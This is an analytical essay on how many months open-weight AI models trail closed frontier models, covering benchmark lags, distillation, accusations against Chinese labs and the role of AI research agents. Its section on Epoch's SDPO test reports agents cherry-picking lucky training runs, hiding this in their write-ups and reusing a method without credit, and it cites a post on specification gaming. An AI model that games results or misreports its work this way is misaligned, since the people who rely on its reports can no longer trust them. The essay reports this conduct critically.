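Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag using its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score and the release of the open model's weights.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on September 1. Measured the same way, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175.

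On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 at its release, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so release-day figures are its low points. If a single lab released a model 64 days behind every six months, and nobody else released anything, the lag would rise from 64 days to about 247 before each release and average about five months.

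A difference of a few points can also change the measured lag by months, because the best closed score rises in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 from January 1 and a new one scores 330 on July 1. If an open-weight model scores 301 on September 1, the first closed model to match it was the July one, so the lag is two months. If it scores 299, the first to match it was the January one, so the lag is eight months.

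### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The comparison was generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

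The scores are uncertain enough to justify some leeway in interpreting them. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, which includes the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Direct comparisons between two models are more precise than these ranges suggest, but small differences still mean little.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of both models' hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later cyber estimate.

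| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Five subjects, including private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
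| CAISI | Four subjects, including a private test | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months (about 4 for cyber alone) |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its nine tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result, and developers could not have trained on two of them.

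CAISI scores models the way examiners score students who took different tests. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI estimates both from which models solved which tasks, then rescales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

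The private tests showed the widest gaps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8, but CAISI's PortBench scores were 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8.

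One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI finds it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, so it thinks its own four-month figure may be too low. But PortBench also tests a different kind of work from SWE-Bench, so some of the gap may reflect a real weakness at long, unfamiliar tasks. The three public maths tests provide little evidence either way, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on each.

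Long tasks produced larger gaps in the British tests too. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. AISI also ran both open-weight models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a frontier model for cyber even then. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

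Estimates of the same model's lag in cyber skills can differ depending on which skills are tested. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test turning vulnerabilities into attacks, which would lengthen GLM-5.3's measured lag.

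The frontier also moves unevenly. Epoch found that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the earlier cyber trend. A jump that large can lengthen the lag even if no follower has slowed down. In July, AISI found that the gap for open-weight models had shrunk from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months, but warned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps.

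Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that a single scale hides this cycle. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own tests. They find that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This catch-up time differs from the lag behind the current frontier, because the leader has advanced by the time a follower matches its first model. The finding also rests on three eras and on the analysts' choice of models and tests.

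All these figures leave out models that labs have finished but not released. If Anthropic uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot releases a matching model two months later, the public lag is two months and the true lag is four, unless Moonshot also held its model back. Axios reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks, which shortens the public lag.

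### What a short lag shows

Moonshot has much less compute than Anthropic, yet it matched a Claude model's overall score 64 days after the model's release. A follower with Moonshot's skill and Anthropic's budget should need no longer. So any know-how that Moonshot lacked kept Anthropic ahead on that score for at most 64 days, plus the time Anthropic had the model before release. On this evidence, know-how protects a lead in general test scores for a few months.

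The limit is looser for abilities that public tests measure poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open-weight models match or beat closed ones at building web pages but are well behind in expert office work. In human-style gradings of office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points, which means graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete.

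The lag has also stayed fairly steady, contrary to forecasts that it would close. Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, although almost every part of the training recipe changed in between. A standing lead would produce this pattern. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open and closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to 14. Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but different groups, since Meta's Llama models were open-weight and American.

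But Moonshot could have matched Claude's scores without learning how Anthropic trained Claude. Whether it did depends largely on distillation.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival's paid service usually returns only text, so followers train on that instead. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but almost everyone uses it.

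A follower picks areas where its own model, the student, is weak and sends many thousands of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher. It discards wrong or badly written answers and trains the student to produce the rest. The student then doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error, which saves compute. Suppose the student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning would use about 10 million tokens to find one correct solution. A teacher that solves the problem half the time would produce one in about 20,000 tokens.

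The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts, which gives reinforcement learning a score when no ordinary program can check the answer. Leading labs hide their models' raw reasoning, but a follower can ask one of those models to explain step by step how it might have reached a given answer, then train on the explanation.

DeepSeek provided the clearest public demonstration when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives percentage scores on a hard maths competition (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Size counts only the parameters a model uses for each token.

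| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The students kept almost all of the teacher's skill at ordinary maths problems. The 7-billion-parameter student, a fifth of the teacher's size, scored fewer than five points below the teacher on MATH but 22 below it on GPQA, a set of science questions that require a lot of stored knowledge. The smallest student did only a little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Epoch doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

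### How much compute it saves

In the same results, the estimated saving from distillation varies widely by test. Epoch found that the student models needed several times less pretraining compute than usual to reach their GPQA scores, but at least hundreds of times less for MATH. An average across many tests is a better guide to general ability, but there is less evidence about the saving on that measure. Olmo 3 achieved a sixfold saving in training tokens, which is only an upper limit on the saving from distillation because other methods contributed too. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models that taught them, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold.

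A saving of that size would explain much of the short lag. At the growth rates in the opening worked example, a tenfold gap in effective compute equals a lag of about ten and a half months. A fourfold saving from distillation would reduce the gap to 2.5-fold, or about four months, which is what Epoch measured. A threefold saving would leave five and a half months, and a sixfold saving just over two. The match at fourfold doesn't prove that distillation explains the lag, since other kinds of copying also help followers.

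Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Ordinary progress in algorithms over those months accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Distillation and Moonshot's own techniques may explain some of the remaining sevenfold difference. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

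Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, compared with trillions in a pretraining run. But the follower still needs a capable base model, and Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's point that broad reasoning skill usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well. Z.ai, for instance, said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This doesn't show how much of that post-training used other companies' outputs. Distilled models may also do worse outside the areas they were tuned for, which could explain some of the weak results on private tests.

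### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic made the first detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the labs through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

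Distillation seems to have mattered much more to some labs than to others. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve post-training. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were the same length, they would total a little over 1 billion tokens, less than a third of what it took to distil R1.

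Anthropic later reported much heavier use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists Anthropic's September figures, which cover different periods for different labs. As daily rates, they come to about 1.6 million exchanges for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot and 200,000 for Z.ai. Moonshot had the best open-weight model with less than a sixth of Alibaba's traffic, so what a lab does with the outputs evidently matters as well as the volume. However, Anthropic counts only the traffic it detects, and Alibaba may have used the data for other purposes.

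On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' approach to development. China's commerce ministry rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations and uses them to argue for export controls, but they could still be true. More importantly, neither Anthropic nor the agencies have measured how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

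The sharpest dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop it. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. He did not explain how the government knew. He also said the administration supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation, and objected only to large-scale covert copying.

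*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that critics replied within a day. They pointed to the lack of evidence and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so copying it isn't theft of intellectual property. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15.

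Xian's objection is good against the claim that Fable 5 was the foundation of K3, since nobody pretrains a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 at all. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than 12 days, and MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model in one day. Raschka's dates suggest Fable 5 was available by about June 9, so Moonshot may have had more than 15 days. It could also have distilled older Claude models long before that. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is lawful, not whether it happened or helped.

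The lack of evidence was the strongest objection in July. Anthropic partly answered it in September by attributing more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. But those are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't show which outputs went into K3.

Better evidence may come from what happens now that copying is harder. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Safeguards are already part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, is late. The new chip rule could push its launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the safeguards and still had the shortest lag of Raschka's recent examples, but Moonshot had probably done much of the training before they took effect.

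### Why Amazon trails Moonshot

Amazon is one of the world's richest companies and runs the largest cloud-computing business, yet its model Ergo matched a Claude model from June. K3.1 Pro, released four weeks before Ergo, matched one from September. Raschka describes the two as about three months apart.

That figure is the gap between the two Claude models, not the time Amazon took to reach Moonshot's level. Ergo scored higher than Kimi K3. A closed model had reached K3's score by about late April, but none reached Ergo's until June. So among Raschka's examples, K3.1 Pro was the first Moonshot model to pass Ergo's level, and Ergo came out 27 days after it. By that measure Amazon is about a month behind Moonshot, though it would still need to match K3.1 Pro to catch up.

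People who think compute separates labs would say that a company's wealth matters less than the number of chips it gives its own researchers. Amazon sells much of its computing capacity to customers, including Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars, so Ergo's team may have had far less compute than Amazon's size suggests. This explanation is reasonable, but it can't be tested without figures for each company's research compute. Without those figures, the theory is hard to disprove, because a rich company's lag can always be explained by assuming it gave its researchers too few chips.

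On the view that training is a craft, Moonshot's advantage is practice. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and five notable successors over the next 16 months, so the same organisation repeatedly scaled up, found faults and tried again. Amazon has released its own language models since 2023, but fewer have been near the frontier. If this explanation is right, Amazon's money should close the gap slowly, as its team gains the same kind of experience.

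People who think know-how leaks can point to distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot used Claude heavily while developing K3. Amazon has much more to lose from breaking Anthropic's terms of service, because it is Anthropic's investor and supplier. But Amazon could study Moonshot's published weights, and its passing K3 within about four months is roughly what one would expect if know-how leaks.

Ergo may also not be the best model that Amazon can build, since an open-weight release can understate its maker's know-how. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, five points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released less than two weeks earlier. On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

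## Whether AI research agents spread know-how or lock it in

Labs are giving a growing share of their research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents could help know-how spread, because a lab that is behind can rent them by the day, which is much easier than hiring a rival's researchers. But the companies that build the best agents can use them before anyone else, including to build the next ones.

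### Turning craft into text

Agents may spread know-how because they work from written material. An engineer who wants an agent to restart failed training runs has to write down what counts as a failure, which saved version to go back to and when to call a person. The agent then leaves a log of the commands it ran. Know-how that engineers used to pass on in conversation ends up in instructions, scripts and logs, where new employees can read it and thieves can copy it.

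Agents may be replacing some of the help that OpenAI's researchers get from colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Tay's team at Reka spent much of a year rebuilding this kind of support. A start-up with a good agent might now do it faster, but the agent wouldn't have OpenAI's code and documents to read.

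A model may also be able to write down know-how that experts have never put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 short exchanges that each ended in a young pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each. They asked the model to work out how the experts think and turn that into a guide. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

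They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group of 85 to 99 people a different guide, and compared their replies with experts' replies to the same mistakes. The table gives the average gap on a ten-point scale.

| Guide | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| Model's guide, written without the exchanges | 0.48 |
| Model's guide, written from the exchanges | −0.09 (about level) |

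The last guide did significantly better than the other three conditions, so the record of what experts did helped more than the model's general knowledge or the experts' explanations. The same record did not help a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, when the team repeated the part of the study in which models write the replies.

The know-how was fairly shallow. Most of the gain over the experts' own account came from sounding more caring, and one step in the model's guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general teaching tips from two public web pages worked about as well overall, though they produced less useful replies. GPT-4o also marked the replies, but eight experienced tutors ranked a sample in a broadly similar order. These results fit what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could have stated if asked.

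A lab has a comparable record of which experiments its researchers chose to run and how they turned out. A model might find rules of thumb in it that nobody has written down. This is harder in research than in tutoring, though, because a lab makes few big decisions, learns weeks later whether they were good, and then changes the recipe. The lab that owns the record also gets first use of anything the model finds. Rivals benefit only if those findings leak or reach them inside a product.

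Some people are codifying this know-how in public. OpenRSI, a project with partners at the University of Washington and Berkeley, turns open training projects into exercises in which agents try to beat the human recipe. But practising takes a lot of computing. Each run of OpenRSI's pretraining exercise takes 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or 12 days on 64 of them.

### Using the best model at home first

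Delaney and Acharya (2025) make the opposite case in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Companies keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in-house for months before releasing them. A company loses sales by waiting, but if the model can do the work of engineers and researchers, waiting also keeps a research tool away from competitors. Google already had an internal coding assistant, trained on its own data, that outsiders couldn't buy. Delaney and Acharya expected the most capable systems to become harder for outsiders to see.

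A lead in research agents could sustain itself, because the lab with the best agents would do research fastest and so build the next agents first. The newsletter The Rundown AI thought OpenAI's September figures had substantial implications for competition, though it noted that they include no controlled comparison with competitors.

Delaney and Acharya also saw a weakness in the position. They argued that with the cost of a frontier training run approaching $1 billion, a rival might prefer stealing a finished model to building one. A thief who stole a released model would still be behind, so unreleased models are the main targets. Security has already lapsed at AI companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

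If agents come to hold much of a lab's know-how, theft becomes a bigger threat to its lead than rivals hiring its staff, because anyone who steals a capable research agent's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Whether agents spread know-how or lock it in therefore depends partly on how well labs guard their weights.

### What the labs report about themselves

The table combines figures OpenAI published on November 18, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), with the spending figures from September. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and values agent use at the prices customers pay.

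| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the success rates alone can't show how much the agents improved. Higher spending can also reflect a switch to more expensive models. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the agents, but this is only an opinion about how useful the agents are.

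The differences between tasks matter more for leads. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring runs is one of the routines that newcomers have least chance to practise. If rented agents do it nearly as well as OpenAI's, they help newcomers most where newcomers are weakest. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the September data.

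Google DeepMind reported a quite different result. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

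Both reports could be accurate. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a research project, and the rest goes on choosing ideas, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If agents make the coding five times as fast, it takes 6% of the original time instead of 30%, and the whole project takes 76%. Research then goes only about 1.3 times as fast, an increase that would be hard to see in an index of capability.

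In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to contradict the October finding. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have had newer models in mind, or may have been counting any help from AI, including help that didn't raise the rate of progress. I give the October measurement more weight than the interview.

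The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November assessment of the company by the independent evaluator METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

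If only the leaders had sped up, followers should have fallen much further behind. Suppose the leaders' pace doubled at the end of October 2025, while a follower three months behind kept its old pace. A year later, the follower would have made twelve months of progress at the old pace. The first three months of that progress would have brought it to where the leaders stood at the end of October 2025, and the leaders would have made the other nine months of progress in four and a half months. The follower would therefore be seven and a half months behind.

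Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when it came out in November 2026, though Raschka measured that lag on a different index from METR's, and some private tests show longer lags. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber skills had also shrunk since 2025. Followers seem to have sped up as well, whether through rented agents, distillation or more chips. This counts against the lock-in argument, at least as a description of the past year.

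### Having the paper and still falling short

The leaders' advantage also depends on how much a follower can do with agents when its own people lack experience. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test close to this situation, in which Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a post-training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. SDPO trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

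GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains from outside the rules. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out the lucky results. In its working, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups hid most of this, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

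By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models only had to make a known idea work, but they still didn't match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments had negative results. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model also fell short of the original result.

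This looks like the problem the British laser builders had when they couldn't get the laser to fire despite having the circuit diagram. The paper may leave out settings or tricks that its authors didn't think to mention. The team from ByteDance and Tsinghua had the same trouble with another paper, and had to make five changes to DeepSeek's published method before it passed DeepSeek's score.

A second explanation, which I find at least as likely, is that Fable 5.1 lacked skill at debugging. That would produce the same failure even if the paper were complete. Anyone who has read that a method works should treat a bad first result as a sign of a mistake in their own attempt, but Fable 5.1 apparently treated it as evidence against the method.

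The explanations have different consequences for leads. If the agents fall short because the paper omits something, their owner can't buy the missing information, but the original team can release it by publishing its code. If the agents fall short because they lack skill, the gap shrinks for leaders and followers alike whenever a better model goes on sale.

A control group of people would help show whether the agents fell short because they lacked skill or because the paper leaves out know-how. Epoch could give the same paper, computing time and starting code to experienced researchers who had no part in inventing SDPO. If they matched the published result, the paper contains enough and the agents lacked skill. If they failed until the inventors answered their questions, the inventors have tacit knowledge that the paper doesn't convey. Epoch has tested only one technique so far and calls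 its results early, so the agents' shortfall might differ on another method.

The misleading write-ups also matter. If someone experienced has to check everything an agent produces, renting agents doesn't replace experienced staff, and labs that already have them get more out of the same agents.

### Choosing what to work on

Choosing among ideas depends on research taste, and agents have done badly at it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

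Even a score of 60% is weak evidence of any taste. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, and the best of several guessers would tend to land near the top of that range. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) reports a rerun that month with three newer models, in which two scored near chance and the third below it. The labels themselves are also uncertain, since people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time.

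Models do better when they can test an idea quickly and get a clear score. One public contest rewards the fastest training of a small image classifier. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly tuned the best previous entry, for example by shortening its training schedule, and introduced no new ideas. Fable went further and took the record. The contest tests invention only where each attempt takes little compute, and full-scale pretraining takes a great deal.

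If this pattern lasts, agents will make experiments easier to run without showing which ones are worth the compute. A lab with ten times its rival's chips can test more ideas, good and bad, and a lab with good judgement wastes less compute on the bad ones. So agents could make research taste and compute more valuable while making engineering skill easier to obtain. That would lock in an advantage for experienced researchers and owners of chips, though a rival could still hire the researchers.

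### When the best model is not for sale

How long a company keeps a model to itself affects how far followers fall behind. Suppose the pace of research with the newest model doubles every year, which is roughly what METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply if AI caused all of the acceleration. A follower that gets each model *d* months after the leader then works at 2^(−d/12) of the leader's pace. With a two-month delay, the follower works at 89% of the leader's pace and loses about 1.3 months of progress a year. With a six-month delay, it works at 71% and loses about 3.5 months.

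The follower loses ground because new models speed up research more than old ones. If this year's model helped no more than last year's, a constant delay would cause the follower no further loss. If DeepMind's October finding holds for other labs, the loss would be close to zero.

Followers also need models that are worth renting. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR and found that the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast. Performance on real work is weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark scores overstated the length of task that agents complete 80%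 of the time by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. These results suggest that a follower limited to an older public model loses less than the benchmarks imply.

When a leading lab withholds a model, its followers can't use it as a research agent or distil it. They also don't find out which ideas worked, so they have to spend longer testing their own.

A leading lab that stopped selling its best model would also lose some of the income that buys its chips, and rivals with models nearly as good would pick up the customers. The lab could avoid some of this loss by selling a restricted version while its researchers use the full one, which makes staged release more attractive than secrecy.

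Securing a dangerous model can also slow down its own developers. On August 7, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments because of early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, computing time for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, although work on models other than Astra accounted for about 85% of the drop.

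### Results that would favour either side

A direct test would use tasks that labs already record. OpenAI could sample the research tasks its staff gave to agents in October and run each one with its best internal model, its best public model and a leading open-weight model. If the internal model completed 46% unaided and the public one 44%, using models internally first would give little advantage. If the public model completed only 25%, the leaders would have a private advantage in research, and its size would depend on how long they used models internally before releasing them. OpenAI has proposed that labs publish indicators of AI's contribution to its own development, and this comparison would be more informative about leads than one lab's success rates.

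Another test is how quickly new entrants catch up. If agents spread know-how, a well-funded newcomer with few experienced people should now get near the frontier faster than Mistral and xAI did with founders from leading labs. If well-funded newcomers with good agents keep failing, that would suggest the missing know-how is still in people or private tools.

Lags measured in months could be misleading here. If agents doubled the pace of research everywhere, a capability gap that used to take six months to cross would take three, so the lag would halve even though the gap was the same size. Evidence that know-how is spreading would have to show the gap shrinking, for example in test scores on a common scale or in the effective compute a follower needs to match the leader.

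## How to forecast the length of a lead

To forecast a lead, you have to turn differences between labs into months. The opening worked example did this for one follower, and the same arithmetic gives a general formula:

lag in years = ln(G) / ln(g)

G is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. The formula gives the time the leader took to grow from the follower's current effective compute to its own. It assumes that growth is steady and that labs with equal effective compute build equally good models. Neither assumption is quite true, so the results below are illustrative.

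### Turning a gap into months

At the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, fivefold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. (The opening example used the unrounded efficiency figure and got 14.) At that rate:

- A tenfold gap in compute alone gives a lag of about 10 months.
- A threefold gap in know-how alone gives about 5 months.
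- Both together make a thirtyfold gap and give about 15 months.

Each doubling of the gap adds about three months to the lag, whether the gap comes from chips or know-how, so we can't infer the cause of a lag from its length.

The formula also converts the length of a lead into a gap in effective compute. Most recent estimates put the closest followers three to eight months behind, which corresponds to a total gap of only about two to six times.

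### Why the gap looks too small

The measured lag is shorter than the difference in compute alone would predict. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, which alone should give a lag of almost 10 months. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai, which should give a lag of nearly 11 months, but CAISI measured Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at about six months behind. If American labs also know more than Chinese ones, the predicted lag should be even longer.

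Part of the explanation is that individual labs train models, and several American labs share the national compute total. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That ratio implies a lag of five and a half months, in the middle of the measured range. It accounts for the national figure, leaving none of the lag to be explained by a lead in know-how, but it doesn't explain the case of Anthropic and Z.ai.

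Distillation is the best-supported explanation for the rest. If it lets a follower use a few times less compute, as Epoch AI tentatively guesses, it could cancel both a lead in know-how and part of the gap in chips. The leader may therefore know a good deal that its followers don't, even when the total gap is small.

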